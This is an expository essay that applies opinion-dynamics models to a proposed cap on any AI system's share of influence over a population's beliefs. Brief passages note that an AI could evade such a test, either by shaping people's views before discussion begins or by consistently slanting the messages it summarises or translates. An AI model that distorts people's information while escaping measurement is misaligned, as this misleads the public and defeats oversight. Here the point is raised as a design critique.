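# Limiting one source's share of influence in a network as a test of collective epistemic health

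## Influence shares in a network of opinions

Opinion dynamics is the study of how people's views change as they hear the views of others. In its oldest models, each person holds a number, such as an estimate of next year's inflation or the probability of a war. They hear some other people's numbers and move to a weighted average of them. If everyone keeps doing this, the group's final opinion is itself a weighted average of the members' starting opinions. The weight on one member's starting opinion is that member's *influence share*. If a member with a share of 0.2 had started ten points higher, the group would have ended two points higher.

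Golub and Jackson (2007), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, proved that a large group of people who repeatedly average their neighbours' opinions settles on the truth if and only if the largest share of influence shrinks towards zero as the group grows. An AI system that many people consult could plausibly hold a larger share than any human adviser, so one possible safeguard is a cap on any one source's share. Whether such a cap would be sound and checkable depends on what a share is and what determines its size.

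### The DeGroot model

The simplest model carries the name of the statistician Morris DeGroot, who published it in 1974. It has two ingredients: everyone's starting opinion and a table of weights, the trust matrix W. Row i of the table lists how much weight person i gives each member of the group, possibly including themselves, and every row sums to 1. In each round all members replace their opinions with the weighted averages that their rows prescribe:

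p(t) = W p(t−1), and therefore p(t) = Wᵗ p(0),

where p(t) is the list of opinions after t rounds. The weights never change.

This is a reasonable account of a first conversation. If person i treats the others' opinions as independent noisy readings of the same fact, and weights each by its apparent precision, then the first round matches Bayesian updating for normally distributed noise. In the second round, however, person i hears opinions that already reflect one another, and perhaps i's own, but treats the repeated information as new. Golub and Jackson deliberately keep this naive updating as a tractable first approximation. They also cite three-person laboratory experiments by Choi, Gale and Kariv, whose subjects updated fairly well in some circumstances but poorly when they had to deal with repeated observations or indirect information of uncertain origin.

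*A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (Proskurnikov and Tempo, 2017) traces DeGroot's model to the social psychologist John French, who in 1956 was looking for a measure of social power, a person's ability to control the group's outcome. In French's version, each person takes the plain average of their own opinion and the others they can see. French stated conditions for consensus without proving them, and the mathematician Frank Harary later corrected and proved them. DeGroot, who came from applied statistics, wanted to know how a panel of experts might merge their subjective probabilities into one distribution, and he allowed any set of weights.

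Golub and Jackson illustrate the model with a group of three. Person 1 splits attention equally between persons 2 and 3, person 2 listens only to person 1, and person 3 listens only to person 2. The rows of W are therefore (0, 1/2, 1/2), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). With starting estimates of 60, 90 and 120, the rounds go like this:

| Round | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 90 | 120 |
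| 1 | 105 | 60 | 90 |
| 2 | 75 | 105 | 60 |
| 3 | 82.5 | 75 | 105 |
| 4 | 90 | 82.5 | 75 |
| 5 | 78.75 | 90 | 82.5 |
| Limit | 84 | 84 | 84 |

The group settles on 84, although the plain average of the starting estimates is 90.

One of the two conditions that guarantee a group settles on a single number is that the network is strongly connected, meaning that a chain of attention leads from every person to every other. An average never lies outside the range of the numbers that go into it, so the gap between the highest and lowest opinion cannot widen. In a connected group, somebody at the bottom of the range always listens to somebody higher up, and somebody at the top always listens to somebody lower down.

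The network must also be aperiodic, meaning that the lengths of its closed loops of attention have no common divisor above 1. The example is aperiodic because it has a loop of length two (1 to 2 and back) and one of length three (1 to 3 to 2 to 1). If person 3 listened to person 1 instead of person 2, every loop would have even length. Person 1 would then move to 105 and the other two to 60, and they would swap these positions every round forever. In a connected group, this cannot happen if at least one person gives some weight to their own previous opinion.

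When both conditions hold, everyone's opinion eventually contains a portion of everyone's starting opinion. In the group of three, this takes five rounds. By then, any two members have at least three-quarters of their weights in common, so the gap between the highest and lowest opinions shrinks to at most a quarter of its size every five rounds.

The shares follow from a short argument. Whatever the starting opinions p, the group ends at the same weighted average of them, s·p, where s is the list of shares. Now start the clock one round late, with the opinions Wp in place of p. Nothing about the process has changed, so it ends in the same place, and s·p = s·Wp. This can hold for every possible p only if

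s = sW.

For each person j, the equation is sⱼ = Σᵢ sᵢWᵢⱼ. Each listener contributes their own share times the weight they give that person, and the person's share is the sum of these contributions. For the group of three, the equations are s₁ = s₂, s₂ = s₁/2 + s₃ and s₃ = s₁/2. Since the shares sum to 1, they are 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5, and 0.4 × 60 + 0.4 × 90 + 0.2 × 120 is indeed 84. The same weighted sum gives 84 in every row of the table.

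Person 2 has two listeners and person 1 has only one, yet their shares are equal, because person 1's one listener is person 2, who listens to nobody else. Adding up the weight each person receives directly would give incorrect shares of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. Counting does work if all attention is mutual and everyone weights their contacts equally. A person's share is then their number of contacts divided by the sum of everyone's contacts. In a network of French's kind, three people in a row who each also count themselves have shares of 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7.

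Outside that case, a source's share of influence can differ greatly from the weight it receives in a single round. A lone source that never changes its position ends up with all of the influence, however little weight each person gives it per round.

### The Friedkin–Johnsen model

A connected, aperiodic DeGroot group always ends in agreement. Real groups often do not, and Friedkin and Johnsen (1990), in *Social influence and opinions*, accounted for this with one addition: people stay partly attached to the opinion they started with. In the general form of their model, person i updates by

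yᵢ(t+1) = λᵢ Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ yⱼ(t) + (1 − λᵢ) yᵢ(0),

where λᵢ, the person's susceptibility, lies between 0 and 1. Someone with λ = 0 never moves. If everyone has λ = 1 the model is DeGroot's again. The 1990 paper used a single value for the whole group, and later versions let it vary from person to person.

Requiring the two weights to sum to 1 is a substantive assumption. Friedkin and Johnsen (1997) explain in *Social positions in influence networks* that without it, people can end up with opinions outside the group's initial range, which conflicts with experimental observations. Proskurnikov and Tempo note that the model, unlike many competing models, has experimental support, though only for small and medium-sized groups.

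The final opinions are those that one more round of updating would leave unchanged. With Λ for the diagonal matrix of susceptibilities and I for the identity matrix, this gives y(∞) = V y(0), where V = (I − ΛW)⁻¹(I − Λ). The entry in row i and column j of V is the weight of person j's starting opinion in person i's final one. For the same three people, each with a susceptibility of 0.5, the table is:

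| | Weight on 1's start | Weight on 2's start | Weight on 3's start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1's final opinion | 8/13 | 3/13 | 2/13 |
| Person 2's final opinion | 4/13 | 8/13 | 1/13 |
| Person 3's final opinion | 2/13 | 4/13 | 7/13 |
| Mean of the column | 0.359 | 0.385 | 0.256 |

Starting from 60, 90 and 120, they end at about 76, 83 and 102. There is no longer one final opinion to speak of, so the literature takes the mean of the individual final opinions, here about 87, to stand for the group. A person's share is then the mean of their column. In the notation of Tian, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibility optimization for wisdom of crowds*, with Λ for their matrix of susceptibilities, the list of shares is

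x = (I − Λ)(I − WᵀΛ)⁻¹ 1/n,

where Wᵀ is W with rows and columns exchanged and 1/n stands for a list with the entry 1/n for each of the n people. Work on this model usually calls x *social power*. It is the same thing as the influence share.

Tian and colleagues show that the matrix inverse formula can be read as a redistribution of power. Everyone starts with an equal share, 1/n. Each person passes on a fraction λ of all the power they start with or receive, divided among the people they listen to, and keeps the rest. In the group of three, person 2 starts with 13/39, receives 7/39 from person 1 and 10/39 from person 3, and keeps half of the resulting 30/39, which is 15/39, or the 0.385 in the table.

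This reading also explains why stubbornness increases influence. If person 3's susceptibility drops from 0.5 to 0.1 and nothing else changes, the shares become 0.300, 0.266 and 0.435. The person who received the least attention now has the most influence, purely because they pass less of it on. Tian and colleagues prove that a person's share falls whenever their own susceptibility rises, as long as everyone's susceptibility lies strictly between 0 and 1. A map of who listens to whom is therefore not enough to estimate shares reliably. *Boundary-Value Friedkin-Johnsen Dynamics and Influence-Based Centralities on Networks* (2026) makes the same criticism of classical measures of network prominence, which generally leave out both susceptibility and attachment to initial opinions.

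### Centrality and PageRank

Influence shares belong to a well-known family of measures of how central a member is to a network. A list s that satisfies s = sW is a left eigenvector of W with eigenvalue 1. Standard eigenvector centrality applies the same idea to a table of ones and zeros that records only who has a link to whom, while the DeGroot share uses the actual weights.

In the Friedkin–Johnsen model with one susceptibility λ for everybody, V expands into a sum over chains of attention:

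V = (1 − λ)(I + λW + λ²W² + λ³W³ + …).

Influence that travels along a chain of k steps is weighted by λᵏ, so more distant sources count for less. In 1991 Noah Friedkin proposed the column means of this V as a measure of centrality, one of a family that later writers call influence centralities. In 1998 Sergey Brin and Larry Page published PageRank, the formula behind Google's ranking of web pages, which is the same formula with hyperlinks in place of attention. Friedkin and Johnsen (2014), in *Two Steps to Obfuscation*, convert one formula into the other by renaming the symbols.

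How far the common susceptibility matters is visible in the group of three:

| Susceptibility of everyone | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.359 | 0.385 | 0.256 |
| 0.85 (the value in PageRank) | 0.388 | 0.397 | 0.215 |
| Approaching 1 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.200 |

At 0, nobody listens to anyone else and everyone has an equal share of influence. As the value approaches 1, the shares approach the DeGroot values, as Friedkin and Johnsen proved in their 1990 paper. In between, person 2 has a slightly larger share than anyone else, because person 2 receives the most direct attention and short chains count for more than long ones.

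Search engines have done the equivalent computation for the web with PageRank, so computing shares for a very large network is routine once W and the susceptibilities are known. The weights that people give one another, and how far they yield, are much harder to observe than links on the web, which anyone can read.

### What "collective epistemic health" means

Writers on knowledge and society use the phrase "epistemic health" fairly loosely. Piovarchy and Siskind (2023), in *Epistemic Health, Epistemic Immunity and Epistemic Inoculation*, try to define it as a measure of how well a person, community or institution functions with regard to a range of epistemic goods, such as true beliefs and reliable inference. A community can be in poor epistemic health because a government blocks its sources of information, or because its members do not trust one another. They treat epistemic health as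 a cluster concept, in which some features are more central than others and no single condition is decisive. One of their examples comes from the philosopher Joshi, who says social pressure to adopt political stances is bad for "our collective epistemic health" because it stops people from contributing evidence that only they hold.

In a test based on influence shares, collective epistemic health has to mean something narrower, namely the accuracy of the group's final opinion, or how close it tends to come to the truth. If the starting opinions are independent, and person i has influence share xᵢ and a starting opinion with mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ², then the group's final opinion has mean Σxᵢμᵢ and variance Σxᵢ²σᵢ². Its expected squared error is its variance plus the square of its bias. This definition applies only to questions that have a true answer. A group that debates which of two policies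 is fairer may have influence shares, but there is no agreed number to score the outcome against.

Accuracy alone leaves out much of what Piovarchy and Siskind mean by epistemic health. A group can be accurate while depending on one member. Tian and colleagues show that if everybody errs in the same direction, the group's bias is smallest when its least biased member has all the influence. Such a group scores well on accuracy until that member goes wrong.

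The DeGroot process also eliminates diversity of opinion. The three people who began at 60, 90 and 120 end with the same number, and nobody could work out their initial opinions from it. In *Social Influence Network Theory*, Friedkin gives a reason to care about this loss even if accuracy is the only goal. Final opinions never leave the range of the initial ones, so a group that starts out too uniform cannot reach an answer outside that range by discussion alone. Friedkin suggests that some groups would do well to slow their convergence.

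The variance formula assumes, but does not test, that the starting estimates are independent. An influence share traces the final opinion back only to the start of the discussion. If all three people had read the same AI-written summary beforehand, the AI system's share of the discussion would be zero, but its errors would be present in every starting estimate. A source could therefore shape everyone's view and still pass the test if influence is counted only from the start of the discussion.

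A group's ability to correct mistakes depends partly on its members' shares of influence, and a single measurement of accuracy does not capture it. Suppose the DeGroot group has settled on 84 when person 3 learns that the true figure is 100, moves to 100, and resumes averaging. The group ends at 87.2, because person 3's share is only 0.2. The same correction from person 1 or person 2, who each have a share of 0.4, would have moved the group to 90.4. So a group in which one source holds most of the influence is slow to absorb a correction from anyone else, at least while people keep their old weights. This argument for limiting shares does not depend on how accurate the dominant source is.

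Friedkin lists, as one possible goal for a group, an influence system whose outcome hardly changes when any one person switches position. This is close to a limit on one source's share of influence, though Friedkin was not writing about AI. The concern arose from survey data on 267 members of five school-board policy groups, who disagreed about whether schools with weaker results should get extra resources. In one group, 61% favoured the same funding per pupil for all schools. When Friedkin simulated one central-office administrator changing position, the figure fell to 6%. Nobody observed the administrator changing sides, so the result depends on the model and on estimated starting positions, but it suggests how much one person with a large share of influence can change a group's opinion in an ordinary institution.

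Applied to AI, the proposed criterion requires that no single AI system's influence share exceed a stated cap. The share is counted in a given population, on a question with a true answer, after all rounds of updating.

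## What is proved about the largest share and accuracy

### The theorem for growing groups

Golub and Jackson's theorem concerns a sequence of networks, one for each group size n. In each network, everyone starts with a noisy reading of the truth μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. The readings are independent and correct on average, and each has a variance of at least some fixed σ² > 0, so none is arbitrarily precise. People then average in DeGroot's way until their opinions settle. Golub and Jackson call the sequence *wise* if, for any margin of error, the probability that anyone's final opinion misses μ by more than that margin goes to zero as n grows. They prove (Proposition 2) that the sequence is wise if and only if the largest influence share, s₁, goes to zero.

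The proof is a law of large numbers for weighted averages. The group's final opinion has mean μ and variance Σsᵢ²Var(pᵢ), where pᵢ is person i's starting reading. A quantity that always lies between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1, and no share exceeds s₁. Therefore

variance ≤ Σsᵢ² ≤ s₁Σsᵢ = s₁.

By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability of missing the truth by more than ε is at most the variance divided by ε², which here is at most s₁/ε². If s₁ shrinks to zero as the group grows, this probability does too. But the most influential person's error alone contributes at least s₁²σ² to the variance. If s₁ stays above some fixed positive level as the group grows, the variance also stays above a fixed positive level, and the final opinions cannot converge to the truth.

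Only this second half of the proof needs the lower bound on variance. Without it, a group could be accurate because it gave all its influence to someone who is almost never wrong. This exception matters a lot if the influential source is a well-informed AI system. The rest of the distribution doesn't affect the result, so a sequence of networks is wise either for all readings that meet the conditions or for none of them.

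How quickly a group agrees need not be related to how accurate it is. Golub and Jackson point out that a group where everyone adopts one person's opinion agrees immediately but is not wise. A group whose members keep nearly all their weight on themselves and spread the rest evenly is wise, but it may take arbitrarily long to agree.

### Which networks meet the condition

If all attention is mutual and people weight their contacts equally, each person's share of influence is proportional to their number of contacts. A sequence of such networks is therefore wise if and only if the largest number of contacts becomes negligible relative to the sum of everyone's contacts. Suppose one hub listens to everybody, and everyone else listens to the hub, themselves and 17 others. With n people, the hub has n contacts out of a total of about 20n, so its share stays at about 5% as n grows.

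For one-sided or unequal attention, Golub and Jackson define the *prominence* of a group of people after t rounds. It is the smallest total weight that any outsider's opinion then places on the group's starting opinions. If a group of bounded size keeps its prominence above some fixed level as the society around it grows, the society is not wise. The proof also yields a bound for a single network of any size. If the group's prominence is π and its combined share is s_B, every outsider passes on at least a fraction π of their own share to the group, so

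s_B ≥ π(1 − s_B), and therefore s_B ≥ π/(1 + π).

A source to which everybody gives at least 10% of their weight in each round thus has a share of at least 1/11, or about 9%. A source can stay within a 5% cap only if at least one person gives it no more than about 5.3% of their weight. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, because the source's share can be far larger than the lower bound.

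In a three-page summary, Golub and Jackson state the result on prominent groups as an equivalence, but the full paper proves only the direction given here. The converse fails, for example, when the sequence alternates between networks with a dominant member and egalitarian ones. Such a sequence is not wise, yet no small group stays prominent throughout.

A network can also fail without an obvious leader. In one of Golub and Jackson's examples, people stand in a long line, and each gives 3/4 of their weight to the neighbour on their left and 1/4 to the neighbour on their right. The person at the left end keeps the 3/4 for themselves. With these weights, the shares fall by a factor of three at each step, from 2/3 to 2/9 to 2/27 and so on. The second person receives more weight from others than the first does (1 against 3/4) but has only a third of the first person's share. In a line of a thousand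 people, the first person's opinion takes 999 rounds to reach the far end.

Golub and Jackson give two conditions that together guarantee wisdom. *Balance* requires that the weight any small group receives from outsiders is at most a fixed multiple of the weight it gives them. "Small" means below a size limit that grows without bound as the society grows, possibly very slowly. *Minimal out-dispersion* requires every group above a certain finite size to give at least some minimum weight to any set of people that makes up nearly the whole society. The line is balanced but fails minimal out-dispersion, because the people at its left end ignore almost everybody. A society in which everyone follows one leader can satisfy minimal out-dispersion without being balanced.

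A single source violates balance if a growing number of people consult it with a fixed weight, because the total weight it receives keeps growing while the weight it can give others is at most one. Violating balance does not prove that the society fails, since the two conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Golub and Jackson concede that the conditions can be hard to check for a given sequence of networks.

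### From a vanishing share to a fixed cap

A real population has one size, and a cap is a fixed number such as 5%. A theorem about limits does not apply to it directly, but the same calculation does. If every starting opinion is unbiased and independent with variance σ², the mean squared error of the group's final opinion is σ²Σsᵢ². If the largest share is c, then

c²σ² ≤ σ²Σsᵢ² ≤ cσ².

The left-hand side includes only the most influential person's error. The group's error approaches it when many people split the remaining influence evenly. The right-hand side follows because sᵢ² is at most csᵢ. The group's error equals it when 1/c people each hold a share of c.

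The *effective crowd size*, 1/Σsᵢ², puts this in more familiar units: it is the number of equally influential, independent people who would be as accurate. The bounds place it between 1/c and 1/c². For a thousand people, one of whom holds the largest share while the other 999 divide the rest equally, the numbers are as follows:

| Largest share | Effective size of this crowd of 1,000 | Worst case for any crowd (1/c) | Upper limit for any crowd (1/c²) |
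|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 925 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.05 | 294 | 20 | 400 |
| 0.1 | 93 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 25 | 5 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

A group of 1,000 people in which one source has a 0.2 share of influence is thus about as accurate as 25 people with equal influence. Adding another 999,000 people while that share stays fixed raises the effective size only from 24.6 to 25.0. For a finite population, the theorem means that once one source has a fixed share, adding people soon does little to improve the group's accuracy.

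The gap between the worst case and the upper limit is a weakness of any cap on a single share. A cap of 5% guarantees an effective crowd size of only 20, because twenty sources with 5% each would comply. If their errors are correlated, as those of different AI models often are, the true effective size is even smaller. A limit on Σsᵢ² would track accuracy more closely, but checking it would require estimating everyone's share, or at least all the large ones.

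### The most accurate shares

A cap can only improve accuracy if the source would otherwise have more influence than it deserves. For independent and unbiased opinions with variances σᵢ², Como, Fagnani and Proskurnikov (2025), in *Wisdom of Crowds Through Myopic Self-Confidence Adaptation*, give the shares that minimise the error:

sᵢ* = (1/σᵢ²) / Σⱼ(1/σⱼ²).

A person's best share of influence is proportional to their precision, which is one divided by their variance. Someone with half the variance of the others should have twice as much influence as each of them.

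It takes very particular weights to produce these shares. Putting them into the equation s = sW from the DeGroot model gives, for every person j,

1/σⱼ² = Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ/σᵢ².

DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, showed that when people fail to allow for repetition, their influence depends on their connections as well as their accuracy. They also derived a condition under which a fixed population still aggregates its information optimally: the attention each person receives, weighted by the precision of those who give it, must exactly equal that person's own precision. If everyone is equally precise, every column of W must sum to 1, as every row does. Golub and Jackson describe the condition as a "knife-edge" restriction on the weights.

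However, shares that are slightly off the optimum increase the error only a little. For a group of three with shares of 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5, Σsᵢ² is 0.36, compared with 1/3 for equal shares, so the squared error is only 8% above the minimum. A large group can likewise come very close to the truth with weights that are not optimal, which is why Golub and Jackson's theorem is more encouraging than the exact condition for optimal weights.

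People might also correct the shares without a cap. Como and colleagues study a game in which each person chooses how much weight to keep on their own opinion, solely to make their own final estimate as precise as possible. When people revise these choices one at a time, the group converges to the best shares from any starting point. A badly informed person in a central position ends up listening more to others, which reduces their influence. This would be a good argument against needing a cap if people didn't have to know how accurate, central and self-confident the others are. The result also assumes that everyone takes part. If one member never changes their opinion, the others' final accuracy no longer depends on how much weight they keep on themselves, unless they stop listening altogether.

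Suppose one source is much better informed than anybody else. If it has error variance σ_A², and n other people have independent errors with variance σ² each, the source's best share is σ²/(nσ_A² + σ²). A source with a hundredth of everyone else's error variance should have 9% of the influence in a crowd of a thousand, but only 0.01% in a crowd of a million. A cap of 5% therefore does not reduce accuracy when there are enough independent people, however good the source is.

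This conclusion depends heavily on independence. Suppose instead that everyone's error has a common part with variance τ², perhaps because they all read the same misleading article, as well as an individual part with variance σ². Without an outside source, the group's squared error is τ² + σ²Σsᵢ². It never falls below τ², so the largest share can shrink to zero and the group still misses the truth. Let a source with an independent error now have a share of a, with the n people dividing the rest equally. The squared error is

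a²σ_A² + (1 − a)²(τ² + σ²/n),

and the share that minimises it is

a* = (τ² + σ²/n) / (σ_A² + τ² + σ²/n).

In a very large crowd, σ²/n disappears and the best share depends only on how the source's variance compares with that of the common error. Two examples with the same pair of variances come out very differently:

| | Common error 0.04, source 0.01 | Common error 0.01, source 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
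| Best share for the source | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Squared error at the best share | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Squared error with a share of 5% | 0.036 | 0.009 |
| Squared error if the source has all the influence | 0.010 | 0.040 |

Capping the source's share at 5% makes the squared error about 4.5 times the achievable minimum in the first case, but only 14% above it in the second.

The best share may not be the right comparison, since an uncapped source would not necessarily settle there. If the source would otherwise take all the influence, a 5% cap raises the squared error from 0.010 to 0.036 in the first case and lowers it from 0.040 to 0.009 in the second. Roughly, a tight cap on a source that would otherwise dominate helps if the source is less accurate than the crowd's average and harms if it is more accurate. Whether the source is more accurate will often vary by question, so a single cap for all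 questions is bound to be wrong for some of them.

The case for a large share also requires the source to be free of the mistake that everyone else makes. If the source has the same common error and adds its own noise with variance ν², no choice of shares removes the common error. The source's best share is then (σ²/n)/(ν² + σ²/n), which goes to zero as the crowd grows. An AI system that has learned a popular misconception from the population's writing would be in this position on that question, even if it were more accurate than any individual.

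### Biased starting opinions

Eger (2018), in *(Failure of the) Wisdom of the crowds in an endogenous opinion dynamics*, calls the assumption that starting opinions are correct on average "largely implausible" and drops it. In Eger's model, a group discusses one topic after another and learns the true answer after each. Everyone then gives more weight to those whose opinions came within a certain distance of it. If nobody is biased, large groups still reach the truth. If some people are biased, the consensus is generally a mixture of biased and unbiased opinions, and with enough biased people it can be arbitrarily far from the truth.

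Judging people by their track records can favor biased people, because it rewards consistency as well as being right on average. Suppose errors are normally distributed. An expert who is right on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points, comes within 5 points of the truth 38% of the time. Someone whose estimates average 3 points too high, with a standard deviation of only 2, does so 84% of the time and therefore gains trust faster. But the average of a hundred such experts typically misses by about 1 point, while the average of a hundred people with the bias still misses by about 3, so a large group can do better by ignoring a source that honestly earned a large share of influence.

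Tian and colleagues ask which shares of influence minimise the group's squared bias, (Σxᵢδᵢ)², in the Friedkin–Johnsen model, where xᵢ is person i's social power and δᵢ their bias. If all the biases have the same sign, they cannot cancel, so the squared bias is smallest when the least biased members hold all the influence. This requires the least biased members to keep some attachment to their initial opinions and everyone else to keep none. Any cap that stops the least biased members from holding all the influence then makes the group more biased.

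If everyone overestimates, the least biased members are the people whose estimates are lowest on average. We can therefore find them without knowing the truth, as long as we know the direction of the error.

If some people err upwards and others downwards, a cap need not conflict with low bias. One of Tian and colleagues' examples has five people with biases of −2, 5, 3, −6 and 1. Their chosen shares remove the group's bias and give the first person 35%, but many other sets of shares also remove it. Equal shares leave a bias of 0.2, and moving about three percentage points of influence from the second person to the first eliminates it, with a largest share of about 23%.

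The result for same-sign biases also depends on treating bias as more important than variance. Tian and colleagues defend this by arguing that a group with a small variance around a wrong answer still performs poorly. Minimizing mean squared error instead can change the source's best share. Suppose a very large crowd, whose individual errors average out, is 10 points too high, and one source is only 4 points too high on average. If the source's answers have a standard deviation of 20, its best share is about 14%, and capping it at 5% raises the mean squared error only from 92 to 95. If the standard deviation is 2, its best share is 100%, and the same cap raises the error from 20 to 94.

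Tian and colleagues also prove that in a strongly connected network, any desired list of shares can be reached by some choice of susceptibilities, without changing the trust matrix. In principle, people could therefore bring a source's share below a cap by yielding more or less to others, without changing whom they consult. The proof does not cover networks in which a source listens to nobody. Tian and colleagues suggest that susceptibility is easier to change than the network, for instance through anti-fraud education, but setting it person by person is only realistic for a network of machines.

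### Other ways of updating

The theorem assumes that people keep averaging and never return to their initial opinions. *Consensus and Disagreement* (Banerjee and Compte, 2022) models people who choose among rules of the Friedkin–Johnsen type in their own interest. They choose DeGroot's rule if and only if information travels without noise. With even a little noise, they keep substantial weight on their initial opinions in every round.

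A small largest share achieves less when people keep some weight on their starting opinions. The finite bounds still apply to the average of the final opinions, with social power as the share, but not to each individual's opinion. Someone with susceptibility λ always keeps a weight of at least 1 − λ on their own starting opinion. If λ is 0.5 for everybody, each person's squared error remains at least a quarter of its starting value, no matter how evenly the group divides its influence. A cap could therefore keep the average opinion accurate while most individuals stay badly wrong.

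In both models, people also speak in every round. Online, they more often arrive one after another, read some earlier reactions and post their own once. *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning* (Dasaratha and He, 2017) analyses this case for a question with two possible answers. Each person receives a private signal, sees how confident some of their predecessors are and states their own confidence. Their only mistake is to assume that every predecessor relied on a private signal alone.

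Expressed as log odds (the logarithm of the probability of one answer divided by that of the other), person i's opinion is

aᵢ = zᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼaⱼ,

where zᵢ comes from the private signal and Mᵢⱼ is the strength of the link to predecessor j. The strengths need not sum to 1, unlike the weights in a trust matrix. Someone who sees ten people repeat the same rumour adds it up ten times.

Dasaratha and He define an early person's influence on a later one as the fraction of all chains of observation starting from the later person that end at the early person, with each chain weighted by the strengths of its links. Under fairly mild conditions on the signals and the network, they prove that society learns the correct answer if and only if each person's influence on later people goes to zero.

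This condition closely resembles Golub and Jackson's but is much harder to satisfy. Many ordinary networks satisfy theirs in the DeGroot model. When people speak in turn, almost all common network models fail, because later people see the early speakers both directly and through everyone who followed them. Some individual therefore usually has disproportionate influence. If everybody sees all their predecessors with full weight, the first speaker has half the influence on everyone who comes much later, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on.

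Because the model is so simple, Dasaratha and He can calculate exactly how often society goes wrong. They assume normally distributed signals with a mean of 1 or −1, depending on which answer is correct, and a standard deviation of σ. Their formula is equivalent to Φ(−√N/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and N is the effective crowd size, computed from the influences on late arrivals. If all links have the same strength q, the first speaker's share is q/(1 + q) and N is 1 + 2/q, even with infinitely many people:

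| Link strength q | First speaker's share | Effective crowd size | Chance of settling on the wrong answer, σ = 1 | Same, σ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 3 | 4.2% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 5 | 1.3% | 29% |
| 0.25 | 20% | 9 | 0.1% | 23% |
| 0.05 | 4.8% | 41 | under one in a billion | 5.5% |

For comparison, a person who relies only on their own signal is wrong 16% of the time if σ is 1 and 40% of the time if σ is 4. An endless stream of people who all see one another does better, but only as well as three people who pool their signals. Weaker links reduce the danger because they leave more independent information in what later people see. In a large DeGroot network, by contrast, the density of links does not affect final accuracy.

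In this model, limiting the first speaker's share to about 5% nearly eliminates the risk of a wrong consensus if the signals are good, and cuts it from 33% to 5.5% if they are poor. These figures are for a first speaker who is no better informed than anyone else. An AI system that most people consult before they hear from one another would be in a similar position, though its signal might be much better than theirs.

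## How a small direct weight becomes a large share

Whoever speaks first in a sequence gains influence because later people hear the first speaker's opinion again through everyone who spoke in between. Repeatedly averaging opinions has a similar effect, which is strongest for a source that never changes its position.

### A source that never updates

Amir, Arieli and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Naive Learning in Social Networks*, call such a source a "bot". They prove that if a finite connected network contains a single bot with a constant opinion, and everyone else keeps taking the plain average of their contacts' opinions, everyone ends up with the bot's opinion.

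We can see why by tracing an opinion backwards. We start with any person and repeatedly step to someone the current person listens to, choosing each contact with a probability equal to the weight they receive. The probability that this chain reaches the bot within t steps equals the weight of the bot's opinion in the first person's opinion after t rounds. The chain may take a long time to reach the bot, but in a finite connected network it eventually does, and it stays there because the bot listens to nobody.

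If everyone gives a non-updating source the same direct weight β, the chain misses it with probability 1 − β at each step. The source's influence share after t rounds is therefore

1 − (1 − β)ᵗ,

regardless of how people weight one another. With β = 0.05, the share is 5% after one round, 40% after ten and 90% after 45. With β = 0.01, it takes 230 rounds to reach 90%. The direct weight determines how long the takeover lasts, but not how it ends.

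An outside source can gain a large share of influence even if only one person in the group listens to it. In the group of three from the first section, whose shares are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, suppose person 3 gives 5% of their weight to an outside source and the rest to person 2. In each round, the source gains roughly 0.2 × 0.05, or 1%, of the influence it does not yet have, so it holds half of the total after about 70 rounds. If person 1 were the only listener instead, this would take about half as long, because person 1 has twice person 3's share.

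In this model, only another source that never updates can limit the first one's share. If everyone gives 5% of their weight to one source and 1% to another, the chain ends at the first source five times as often as at the second, so their shares are 83% and 17% and the people have none. Jia, Friedkin and Bullo (2017), in *Opinion Dynamics and Social Power Evolution over Reducible Influence Networks*, prove a similar result for groups that discuss a series of issues, where circles of people who listen to nobody outside end up with all the social power. Twenty equal AI systems that never update could therefore satisfy a 5% cap and still leave people with no influence.

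### Small persistent distortions

A participant can also control the outcome without holding a fixed opinion. Amir and colleagues consider people who slightly misperceive what others think. If everyone hears every opinion as a little higher than it is, opinions rise forever, however small the distortion. The researchers add that one person with such a bias can move the group to any other opinion.

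The speed again depends on influence shares. If person 3 in the group of three always hears person 2's opinion as one point higher than it is, the group's weighted average rises by 0.2 points per round. After 50 rounds, it is 10 points too high.

A cap on influence shares would miss this drift, because the drift doesn't come from anyone's starting opinion. An AI system that summarises or translates people's messages to one another could cause it by consistently shifting those messages in one direction, even if the system's measured share were zero.

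### ε-DeGroot updating

Amir and colleagues propose a repair that they call ε-DeGroot. Each person works out the average of their contacts' opinions, as before, but does not move if their own earlier opinion is within ε of it. Otherwise they move just far enough to be within ε. (For technical reasons, the earlier opinion is the one from two rounds ago.)

Suppose people stand in a long line, each listening to their two neighbours, and all of them agree on the truth until one turns into a bot that is 10 points too high. Under DeGroot's rule, the whole line ends up 10 points too high. Now let ε be 0.1, and suppose the errors fall with distance from the bot, from 8.1 to 6.4, 4.9, 3.6 and eventually 0.1 for the ninth person, with zero for everyone further away. Everybody is then within 0.1 of their neighbours' average, so nobody moves. The people in the original line start with errors no larger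 than these, and their errors can never grow beyond them, because lower opinions around someone never lead them to a higher one. The bot therefore has no effect on anyone more than nine places away.

Under the general theorem, with a small enough ε, all but a limited number of people end up close to the truth with high probability, even with a bounded number of bots and even if everyone else misperceives opinions by up to 0.9ε. The theorem applies only if nobody has more than some fixed number of contacts and the number of people within r steps of anyone grows more slowly than exp(r^α) for every α > 0. A street grid on which people talk only to adjacent households meets both conditions. A network with enough random long-distance friendships fails the second, because the number of people within r steps then grows exponentially.

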